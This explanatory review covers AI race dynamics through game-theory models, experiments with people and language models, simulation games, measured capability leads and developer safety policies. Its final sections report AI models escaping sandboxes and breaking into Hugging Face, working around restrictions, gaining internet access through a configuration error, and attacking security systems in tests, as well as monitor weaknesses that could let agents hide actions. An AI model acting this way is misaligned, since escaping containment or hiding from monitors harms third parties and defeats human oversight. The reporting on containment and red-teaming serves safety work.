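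Two general results still hold when the firms can use any of these strategies. First, if the hazard is below the lower cutoff and the firms discount the future heavily enough, they race permanently in every equilibrium that starts with both at the threshold. The discounting condition is hard to meet, because *r* plus the hazard must exceed (α² + β²)/(α − β), which is 1 in the example, where *r* is only 0.3.

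Fudenberg and Koh's other result is a ceiling on the probability of disaster by any given date, which holds if *r* exceeds α and *g* exceeds one half. A firm can always pause for a while, and its rival, which would also lose its profits in a disaster, then has its own reason to be careful. This guarantees the pausing firm a minimum payoff. An equilibrium with too much risk would give the firms less than this minimum, so it can't exist. If the minimum is higher than the value of joint racing, no equilibrium from a level start has both firms racing forever.

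But cooperation between firms may not be safe. When *r* + λ is less than α and the hazard lies between the two cutoffs, the firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. The threat of a permanent race deters each firm from breaking the arrangement. Everyone else bears the extra risk without being a party to it.

### Hidden models

So far each firm has seen the other's true capability. In practice a firm can have a model for months before releasing it, so the paper adds a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. A firm that secretly abandons pacing gets a head start equal to the lag. When its rival notices and begins to race, the firm that cheated is ahead by (1 − *g*) times the lag, and it stays ahead because neither firm can go faster than full speed.

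At a hazard of 0.15, pacing is worth 5, while cheating is worth 4 if the rival sees it immediately and 4.37 if the rival sees it after a year. Cheating becomes better than pacing only when this lag exceeds about 3.1 years. At a hazard of 0.11, just above the boundary, a lag of little more than six months is enough. At a hazard of 0.2 or more, cheating is never better, however long the lag, and below 0.1 it is better even with no lag. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when pacing is only slightly better than racing.

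Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms may gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. A firm could host "embedded evaluators" from an outside organisation such as METR, which tests frontier models, so that its rival learns of new capabilities before release. The argument for openness is weaker in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, where states that learn they are close may cut safety to win. These states choose only once, so they can't use what they learn to hold each other to a slower pace.

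The version with a lag also assumes that an internal model earns nothing and endangers nobody until its release. But a company could use a hidden model to speed up its own research, which would make cheating more tempting, and it could lose control of the model before the public knew about it.

### Why faster safety progress may not end the race

Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. With a constant hazard, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the upper cutoff from 0.2 to 0.04, and racing is no longer an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.15.

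Racing may remain an equilibrium despite faster safety progress if the hazard grows with distance above the threshold. When the threshold rises quickly, racing firms barely exceed it, so racing also becomes safer and the firms have less reason to stop. Suppose the hazard is κ times the distance above the threshold. At *g* = 0.5, racing is an equilibrium for any κ up to about 0.17. As *g* approaches 1, this limit falls only to 0.04. For κ = 0.03, racing is the only equilibrium at *g* = 0.5. Much faster safety progress makes pacing an equilibrium too, but racing remains one, so the firms still have to coordinate on pacing.

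In the race that remains, the danger builds more slowly. At *g* = 0.9, firms at full speed take ten years to get one unit above the threshold. But they keep moving further above it, and the hazard keeps rising.

### Racing into a shared disaster

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Two players race to deploy AGI, and the first deployment ends the game. With probability π the system is safe and the first player takes most or all of a prize *V*. Otherwise both players suffer a ruin that costs each of them *C*. The first player also pays an investment cost *I*. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

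first: π*V* − (1 − π)*C* − *I*

second: −(1 − π)*C*.

The expected loss from ruin is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever *V* exceeds *I*/π, however large that loss is. But deployment has a positive expected value only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*C*)/π. Tan calls the range of *V* between these two thresholds the "suicide region".

With π = 0.8, *I* = 1 and *C* = 50, the region covers prizes from 1.25 to 13.75. For a prize of 5, going first is worth −7 and going second −10, so a rational player deploys even though it expects a loss. If *C* doubles to 100, the upper end of the region rises to 26.25 and the lower end does not change. A worse disaster therefore widens the range of prizes for which players deploy at an expected loss. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a greater danger makes pacing easier to sustain.

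Most of this contrast comes from what a player expects to happen if it waits. In Tan's comparison, the rival deploys at the same moment with the same chance of ruin, so waiting makes the player no safer. The comparison leaves out the outcome in which neither player deploys and each gets 0, which is better than −7 or −10. If that outcome were available and each player could see the other holding back, the game would be an assurance game. Tan defends the omission by saying that the model describes a race already under way, in which the rival's acceleration is a given. He contrasts it with work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who let players choose whether to cooperate before the race begins and find that they may cooperate if the danger is large enough.

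The cancellation also depends on both players being equally careful. Suppose a player puts its own chance of safe deployment at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7. Going second is now worth −15, and the player would deploy even if the prize were worthless, because it thinks its rival is more likely to cause a disaster. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium". It is largest for developers who fear disaster most and trust their rivals least. Tan doesn't develop the more hopeful case, in which a player trusts its rival more than itself. If the player put its rival's chance at 0.9, it would let the rival go first, because going second would be worth −5 and deploying first would be worth −7.

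Tan is also less optimistic about openness. Proof that a rival is far behind would let the leader take its time, but proof that a rival is about to finish could push a lagging firm to deploy an unsafe system first. Fudenberg and Koh's race has no finish line, so there is no last-minute sprint. A firm that falls behind keeps earning and can still catch up if the leader slows.

Tan's remedies change the payoffs. A penalty of twice *C* on the first player would align that player's private decision with the two players' joint interests. It would have to be paid in advance, because nobody could collect it after a global ruin, and Tan concedes that no company or state could pay that much. Sharing the prize would have the same effect, but in the example the second player would have to receive about 48 percent. Tan thinks a limited disaster that served as a warning would not be enough, because the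 prize for coming first would be as large as before.

### Waiting in order to learn

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models states that can wait to deploy a technology until they understand it better. There are three levels of knowledge, and a state may advance by one level in each period. The state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker and safer one, or wait. At level 3, it can deploy safely and win. Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1, and losing −*e*, where the enmity *e* is below 1, so a state would rather lose than cause a disaster.

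Take two states that are level with each other. If both wait for full knowledge, each has an even chance of winning and expects −*e*/2. If one instead deploys a weaker version that ends the race with probability *q*, and this includes a probability δ of disaster, its expected payoff changes by *qe*/2 − δ. It therefore has no reason to deploy early as long as

δ ≥ *qe*/2.

With *q* at one half and a 10 percent chance of disaster, both states can wait if enmity is 0.3, because the right-hand side is 7.5 percent, which is less than the chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.6, the right-hand side rises to 15 percent and the states can no longer both wait.

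The chance of safe deployment also rises with time in Tan's model, so learning alone doesn't explain why these states can be patient and Tan's players can't. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, a state that holds back may find that its rival does too, in which case it keeps a fair chance of winning later without any risk. They also tried a version in which no level of knowledge is perfectly safe, and found broadly similar results.

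A state that has fallen behind has less to gain from waiting. If enmity is high and its technology is good enough to give it a real chance, it deploys what it has. In one of the paper's examples, this carries an 11 percent risk of disaster, while a state that had caught up could deploy something equally powerful with a 1 percent risk. The leader may respond by deploying early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. *The IAEA Solution* examines a pact that might reassure such a laggard, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer, but when the rewards for being ahead are high, its success depends on how far apart the two states are.

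Partial safety improvements can also backfire. In one case in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, with an enmity of 0.3, both states hold back their most powerful technology when its disaster risk is above about 20 percent but deploy it at every stage when the risk is below about 17 percent. An improvement that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Further improvements would then reduce the overall risk, because the states are already deploying everything they can.

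### Where the safety progress comes from

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threshold rises at speed *g* whether the firms race or pause. In Tan's model, the chance of safe deployment also improves at a fixed rate, and the states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* gain knowledge by chance at a fixed rate. A pause helps in all three models only because time passes. Developers in these models cannot move staff and computing power from capabilities to safety, although some numerical simulations add that choice.

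If pacing affects safety progress, the case for it could be stronger or weaker. Suppose that firms that pace put the freed resources into safety and raise *g* from 0.5 to 0.6. In the example, pacing then beats racing at hazards above 0.08 instead of 0.1. But safety researchers may need more capable models to study or work with. If pacing cut *g* to 0.3, the threshold would rise to 0.14. At a hazard of 0.15, pacing would then be worth 4.17 against 4 for racing, so most of its advantage would be gone.

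## Experiments with people, language models and simulation games

The race models described so far assume that developers calculate which option has the highest payoff and choose it. People playing for real money may behave differently, such as by copying a rival or taking risks once they fall behind. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested this with an online game, described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They registered their hypotheses in May 2024, before the first players took part.

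### The rules of the online race

Two strangers each run a company. In every round they choose between safe and unsafe development without knowing what the other is choosing. A safe choice moves the company forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. Each round also pays each company 1 unit if both choose safe development and 2 if both choose unsafe. If they choose differently, the unsafe company gets 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average and nobody knows which round will be the last.

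The company that is ahead at the end wins 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. A winner can then suffer a setback that wipes out everything it earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. A company that loses the race can't suffer a setback, however often it played unsafe.

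These rules give a player the following expected earnings, in units.

| Player's strategy | Rival's strategy | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | Always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always unsafe | Always unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Always unsafe | Always safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always safe | Always unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Safe once, then unsafe | Always unsafe | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 |

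When the maximum risk is 90 percent, a player whose rival is always unsafe does better by playing safe once and finishing half a step behind than by tying. The player gives up the prize but is certain to keep its small earnings. Against a rival that is always safe, a single unsafe move is enough to win a nine-round race, and it carries only a 10 percent risk of a setback even at the highest risk setting.

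### How people responded to risk

Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. After the first round, participants chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent.

Contrary to the first registered hypothesis, people were no more careful when the risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, although two players who are always unsafe can expect only a quarter as much at the higher risk. The second hypothesis, that people who like risk would play unsafe more often, wasn't supported either. Before the race, each player had picked one of six gambles, from a sure payment to a coin flip between almost nothing and a large sum, and this choice didn't predict how they played.

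The researchers added the 10 percent setting later, after the early results had differed from their predictions. Players in that setting acted unsafely more often, but the comparison is unreliable because the researchers ran the three settings on different dates, and South Africans made up 69 percent of the players at 10 percent but only 23 percent at 60 percent. The difference is no longer statistically significant in regressions that adjust for nationality and other traits and account for the influence that paired players have on each other.

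Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model, in which players tend to imitate strategies that earn more. With fairly strong imitation, it predicts unsafe play of about 99, 98 and 2 percent at the three settings. To get close to the real figures, they had to make imitation weak and random switching common. Real players were much less sensitive to the payoffs than the theory predicts, at least in a game they played once.

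### The rival's last move and falling behind

The players did seem to react to each other. In one of the paper's regressions, an unsafe move by the rival multiplies the odds that a player makes an unsafe move in the next round by about 2.4. A player with a 50 percent chance of making an unsafe move after a safe one by the rival would have about a 70 percent chance after an unsafe one.

The size of this effect depends on the statistical model. The preregistered model gives each pair its own baseline level of unsafe play. In that model, when a player's own last move was safe, an unsafe move by the rival multiplies the odds that the player moves unsafely next by only 1.3, and the effect narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057). In a similar model without the baseline, the odds are multiplied by 1.8. Some pairs may have drifted into unsafe play together, which makes it hard to tell who was following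 whom.

The claim in the paper's title has less support. Domingos and Han examined the effect of falling behind only after their registered hypotheses had failed. When both players had just played safe, each additional step of lead was associated with about 26 percent lower odds of an unsafe move (p = 0.048). Without an adjustment for the player's first-round choice, the figure is 21 percent and not statistically significant. When a player's own last move was unsafe, leaders were estimated to be slightly more likely than laggards to play unsafe again. Some players may therefore have taken risks to catch up, but the data don't show that laggards are generally more reckless. Domingos and Han warn against treating these associations as causal.

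### If a setback hit both players

In the experiment, a setback doesn't harm the rival, whereas an AI disaster would harm careful developers too. People might take more care if a setback harmed both players, but the payoffs wouldn't necessarily give them more reason to.

If a single draw, with a 90 percent chance of disaster, decided whether both players lost everything, the incentives would change. Finishing half a step behind a rival that is always unsafe would be worth 1.7 units instead of 16.6, while tying would still be worth 6.8, so a selfish player would do better to join the race. The same reasoning applies in Tan's model, where the shared loss cancels out when a player compares going first with going second. Two players who trusted each other could still earn 59 units each by playing safe. Some players might also hold back to avoid wiping out a stranger's earnings, but an experiment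 with private setbacks can't measure that.

Players in the game can't pause development. A company that plays safe still moves at two-thirds of full speed, and its caution doesn't make later development any safer. The experiment therefore can't show whether a leader would use its lead to do safety research. The players also couldn't talk or make agreements, though each saw the other's choices, earnings and accumulated risk after every round. Real companies know far less about how careful their rivals are. If people copy what they see, more openness could spread careless behavior as easily as careful behavior.

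The stakes were small, with a maximum bonus of £5 for about 20 minutes' work, and participants didn't answer to investors or a government. Their reaction to a rival's last move is probably the result most likely to carry over to AI developers, because people often copy their partner's last move in other repeated games too. The strategies in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also depend on this reaction, since a threat to race works only if rivals respond to each other.

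### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Phu-Hoa Pham and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the human players were unsafe 56 percent of the time. The figure was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 for Claude Opus 5 and 54 for GPT-5.4-nano. Three Gemini models were unsafe between 73 and 83 percent of the time.

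The models also responded differently to the maximum risk. The table gives the percentage of unsafe choices for five of them (the human figures exclude the first round).

| Maximum risk | People | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 83.8 | 57.7 | 12.3 |
| 60% | 55.8 | 80.1 | 72.3 | 70.8 | 49.6 | 15.1 |
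| 90% | 56.4 | 69.9 | 53.9 | 62.6 | 56.7 | 14.5 |

Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Its average unsafe rate of 33 percent suggests that it also played safe at the middle risk. Playing safe works well against a copy of itself, because two players who are always safe earn 59 units each. It might work badly against one of the Gemini models, but the study doesn't include races between different models.

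GPT-5.4-nano's average is almost the same as the human one, but the averages don't show how varied the human players were. The researchers found eleven common patterns across the first five rounds of all the races. The people played all eleven, whereas 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fitted three of them and all of Claude Opus 5's fitted two. More than half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none. A simulated industry of copies of one model would therefore look much more uniform than a group of people, and it could lack the unusual player who starts a race or refuses to join one.

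Describing the executive as fond of risk changed the models' play far more than people's own liking for risk changed theirs. Pham and colleagues described the company's executive in one of six ways, from very cautious to very fond of risk. Unsafe play was 50 to 98 percentage points higher with the most risk-loving description than with the most cautious one, depending on the model. An executive who asked a model whether to slow down might get an answer that mostly reflects how they had described themselves. Two advisers using different models could also get opposite answers to the same question.

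It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. Its play also depended on irrelevant details. When the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, the story around the game affected the model's choices if P meant safe, in one case by 34 percentage points, but not if Q did. Stronger models may understand the game much better, but a sensible-looking series of moves isn't evidence that they do. Anyone using a model as an adviser should first check that it can do the calculations.

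### Races with more companies

Pham and colleagues also ran races among three, four and five companies, using only the two small OpenAI models. As the number of companies rose, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither language model showed the steady rise in danger that many game-theory models would predict, but this is a poor test of those models because adding a company also changes the payoff of each choice, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and number of companies.

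With no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. With a risk-loving executive, it made them more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent). The researchers suspect that this happened because unsafe moves are faster, so the companies that take the most risks tend to become the leaders, and not because leading made companies take more risks. The same problem affects any attempt to learn from real companies whether being ahead makes a developer careful.

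### Expert role-playing games

Simulation games allow less control over conditions than experiments do, but they can represent a more detailed world. In *Intelligence Rising*, two teams play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies such as Microsoft or Tencent. Each turn covers about two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, from treaties to cyberattacks, and divides its research effort between capabilities and safety. Teams can keep these choices secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often with dice, as the race moves towards "radically transformative AI", roughly what others call AGI.

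*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and two colleagues, draws on 43 of these games, played between 2020 and 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, and 39 included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

No team delayed deploying its most advanced system because of safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Companies spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, but those racing for the most advanced systems put most of their research into capabilities. They left safety work until the last moment or tried to get governments to pay for it.

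In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, at least one important team usually broke the agreement. Theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events, so a team could build a lead all game and lose it in the final turn. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from deploying. Katzke and Futerman derive this danger from theory, though the players may have had the same theories in mind.

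Several teams often finished at about the same time. Each then rolled separately for the safety of its system, and a single failure led to a bad ending. If each system had an 80 percent chance of being safe, two systems would both be safe 64 percent of the time, and three would all be safe only 51 percent of the time. Under this rule, a careful winner gains little if a careless rival finishes soon afterwards.

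Some groups paused development before reaching the most advanced systems. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that these games often ended better, but admit that such caution may be less realistic. An early pause was evidently easier to choose than a delay at the end, when a team had finished its system and rivals were close behind.

### How the rules shaped the games

Some of these patterns come from the design. The creators built the game so that companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early, and then observed governments struggling to keep up. They found nationalisation easier in China than in the United States, but American teams that tried it had to pass extra checks, which represented opposition in Congress or the courts. Facilitators secretly asked the parties to a treaty whether they wanted to break it, which may have given some players the idea. How easily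 they could break the treaty depended on how much effort had gone into verification, so the games can't provide independent evidence that verification works.

The way a game ends also affects how teams play. A team that delays in the last turn may never get to use its system, and nobody can punish last-turn cheating once the game is over. Real developers expect to go on dealing with each other, unless they believe that the first superintelligence will end the competition. The online experiment avoids part of this problem by hiding which round is the last.

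The value of a pause also depends on the facilitator, who judges how safe the final system is before a dice roll decides the outcome. Facilitators differed in how they judged safety. The better endings after a pause may therefore reflect the facilitators' belief that more time for safety research helps. Even teams that had kept to an agreement until they were highly confident in their system usually had to roll the dice.

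The evidence comes mostly from the memories of three facilitators, who had helped design the game and co-wrote the paper. They had filled in a report form after only 17 of the 43 games, and they describe how common most patterns were with words such as "often" instead of counts. The finding that no team delayed deployment is unusually clear, and it is more telling because so many players already worried about AI safety. However, the world they risked was imaginary, so they had nothing to lose by deploying.

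These games are better at suggesting what could go wrong than at showing how often it would. Running them also made the facilitators more worried about war and led them to think that a good outcome often requires an agreement that whoever gets advanced AI first will respect other states' independence. A government that expects to survive if it comes second has less reason to attack the leader, much as a smaller winner's advantage favours restraint in Roussel and colleagues' model. But the winner would have to keep its promise once it no longer needed to, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues think that making that promise credible would take unprecedented cooperation on the most sensitive military technology.

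## Measured leads and what developers have done under competition

Whoever designs a game or model of the race chooses the size of the lead, but researchers have to estimate the real lead, mostly from the test scores of AI models that companies have released. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index provides a public record of which AI model was ahead at any time and by how much, although it covers only those that outsiders can test.

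### Changes at the top

GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports a count by Jaeho Lee, a researcher at Epoch, in which the top place changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

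The seven-week figure is for individual models, and a company can stay in front for longer than any of its models. If OpenAI releases a model that beats its own previous one, that counts as a change of lead even though no rival has overtaken the company.

The margins were often tiny. On Epoch's scores, Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5 in November 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 153.7 in December. On February 5, Anthropic and OpenAI released models that scored 155.3 and 155.9. Two weeks later Google passed both with 156.6, and two weeks after that OpenAI reached 157.7. The confidence interval for the last score runs from about 155 to 165, so some of the 17 changes may be noise.

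By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led with a score of 166, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol with 162, according to *Jaeho Lee*, an Epoch AI page that collects this researcher's findings. GPT-5 had scored 150 thirteen months earlier, so the top score had risen by about 1.2 points a month. Astra's two-point lead over Anthropic equaled about seven weeks of progress at that rate. But Anthropic's model led on software engineering, 167 to 164, and that lead may be more important if AI systems do much of the programming in AI research.

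### How far behind open and Chinese models are

Open-weight models have weights that anyone can download. Chinese companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek make many of the best ones, so the lag of open models is a rough guide to China's position. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards estimate that the lag was about four months in the first part of 2026. An earlier Epoch estimate put it at three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

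To get the newer figure, they took the best open model available on each day from January 1 to May 28 and found the last day on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To judge significance, they randomly resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. An open model counted as level if it beat the closed model in at least 5 percent of the resamples.

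Under a stricter rule, which requires the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag is six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, above GPT-5 but below Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out five months earlier. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The same data could support a reported lag of four, six or eight months, depending on the measure.

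*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives a shorter estimate, using a different index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5, the best closed model at the time, had already scored 60, and this lag doesn't measure how long an open model would need to reach that score. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to any single number because it hides which capabilities the open models have matched.

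Most of these figures are probably too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference could come from poor hosting, since private testers sometimes run open models through outside companies that may run them badly.

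The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists separate estimates for cybersecurity and for working out from photos how to assemble furniture. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has compared two Chinese models with the frontier on cyber tasks. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates the lead of the United States as a whole.

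| Comparison | Months | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, generous rule | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, strict rule | 6 | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2 and the first closed model at its level | 3.4 | yaroslavvb |
| Open and closed models, cybersecurity | 6–7 | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, furniture assembly | about 7 | Epoch AI |
| Two Chinese models and the frontier, cyber tasks | 4–7 | UK AI Security Institute |
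| China and the United States, current lead | 4–8 | AI Futures Project |
| China and the United States, catch-up time if the US stopped | about 12 | AI Futures Project |

The last two rows are judgements, not measurements, and they matter most to a government considering a pause. The AI Futures Project thinks the catch-up time is longer than the lead because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. If the United States stopped, China would soon have nothing new to copy. To cover four to eight months of American progress in twelve months, China would have to move at one-third to two-thirds of the American pace.

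A shortage of chips could make China slower still, because a developer that has to make its own discoveries needs to run more experiments than one that can copy. Epoch AI estimates in *Our latest work* that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, though a single data centre is a poor measure of a country's capacity.

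### Hidden models, copied models and stolen ones

Release dates show when a company chose to publish a model, which may be long after it had the capability. OpenAI was testing Astra by early August 2026 and had not released it by September 1. During those weeks, anyone judging by public models would have put OpenAI at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, four points below Astra. At the pace of the past year, four points is about three months of progress.

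Epoch makes the same point about closed developers in general, which sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. When they do, the true gap between closed and open models is wider than the measured one. Between two closed developers, the measured gap could be too large or too small, because each may have a better model in-house. A developer with a public lead of seven weeks might privately be several months ahead, or not ahead at all. This matters because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that can hide its progress for long enough may gain by cheating on a joint slowdown.

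Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, also shortens a lead. It lets a rival learn from the leader's product without knowing how the leader built it, but only if the rival can query the model. A leader that stops training but keeps selling its current model lets distillers approach that model's capabilities but gives them nothing better to learn from. Theft of the weights is worse because thieves can also take models the leader has never released.

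The AI Futures Project thinks that American companies are far from secure against a determined state. If they race to superhuman AI, China could steal it almost as soon as one of them builds it. The group concludes that a country that slowed its capability work and hurried to improve security might have a larger lead at the dangerous stage than one that raced. Whether that is right depends on how fast security can improve, which the group doesn't estimate.

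Even a well-guarded lead only delays others from gaining the same capability. In a test that Epoch published in October, GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's cyber index, turned Firefox security fixes that users hadn't yet received into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. If open models continue to lag by six to seven months, one as good at hacking as Astra will appear in the spring of 2027, and its makers will be unable to recall it.

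### Promises that depend on rivals

Several frontier developers have published safety policies that commit them to safeguards once their models reach certain capabilities. A competitor clause lets a developer relax these requirements if a rival goes ahead without comparable precautions. OpenAI included one in the 2025 version of its policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly.

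A clause like this resembles the strategies in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where a firm slows down only while its rival does. It might discourage a rival from cutting corners, since the rival would know its advantage wouldn't last. But if every company had such a clause, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them. The company that wants to relax its rules also gets to judge whether its rival's safeguards are comparable.

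In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Keeping the pledge could have caused the company to fall behind its competitors, but without it, outsiders have no such promise to hold Anthropic to when competition is most intense.

These policies can still constrain a developer, though the developer can also change them. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It stopped internal work that didn't meet stricter security standards and slowed the model's development, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework.

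### OpenAI's August pause

Concern about Astra was only one reason for the slowdown. In July, OpenAI models had escaped from a sandbox (an isolated environment for running untrusted software) during a test and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved. When OpenAI described another new model, built to work on long tasks, it explained why containment was getting harder. Earlier models had stopped at a restriction and gone back to the user, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

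OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes several pauses of different lengths. Immediately after the break-in, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored limited code execution, then checked each kind of work separately before allowing that work to resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release.

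OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the run on August 28, once new safety and security requirements were in place, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on September 1. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products had continued throughout.

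Most of the effort that OpenAI describes went into containment. Engineers isolated research systems from the internet and from each other, attacked them to find weaknesses, and extended monitoring of models' reasoning and actions. If a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical boundary and staff can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new systems first, so for a while that work had priority over capability research. This was partly a redirected pause, but it mainly produced a more secure laboratory rather than a better method of alignment.

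OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models being monitored. Published figures for this kind of safety tax are rare, and this one varies by type of work. Experts told Fortune that the computing costs of investigating the break-in were probably between $4 million and $15 million. That is small for a frontier developer. Epoch estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or a little over $100 million a day. The delay to research probably cost OpenAI far more than the investigation.

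It is hard to tell how much safer the pause made Astra. OpenAI gave its models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left them a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59 percent for Sol. But OpenAI attributes the improvement in alignment to "several long-running alignment workstreams", some of which changed early stages of training, so much of the progress may have come before the pause.

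Anthropic didn't join in. Days before OpenAI's announcement, it had said that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* said the disagreement could put the two companies on different release schedules while both were preparing to go public. It also noted that both were slowing some releases but "neither is stopping".

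### The September pause and the cancelled model

OpenAI paused again only weeks after restarting its largest run. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident and halted both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It resumed both on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

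OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents search its own defences for weaknesses. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services. They could use these to escape from sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet, although OpenAI says they found no trivial route that would also have hidden them from its monitors. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web systems use. The pause therefore somewhat helped other companies, which could fix the same software.

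OpenAI restarted training after making repairs and cutting off internet access. It disclosed this three weeks later, on October 23, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. A day before the disclosure, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, had published findings from a pilot review earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

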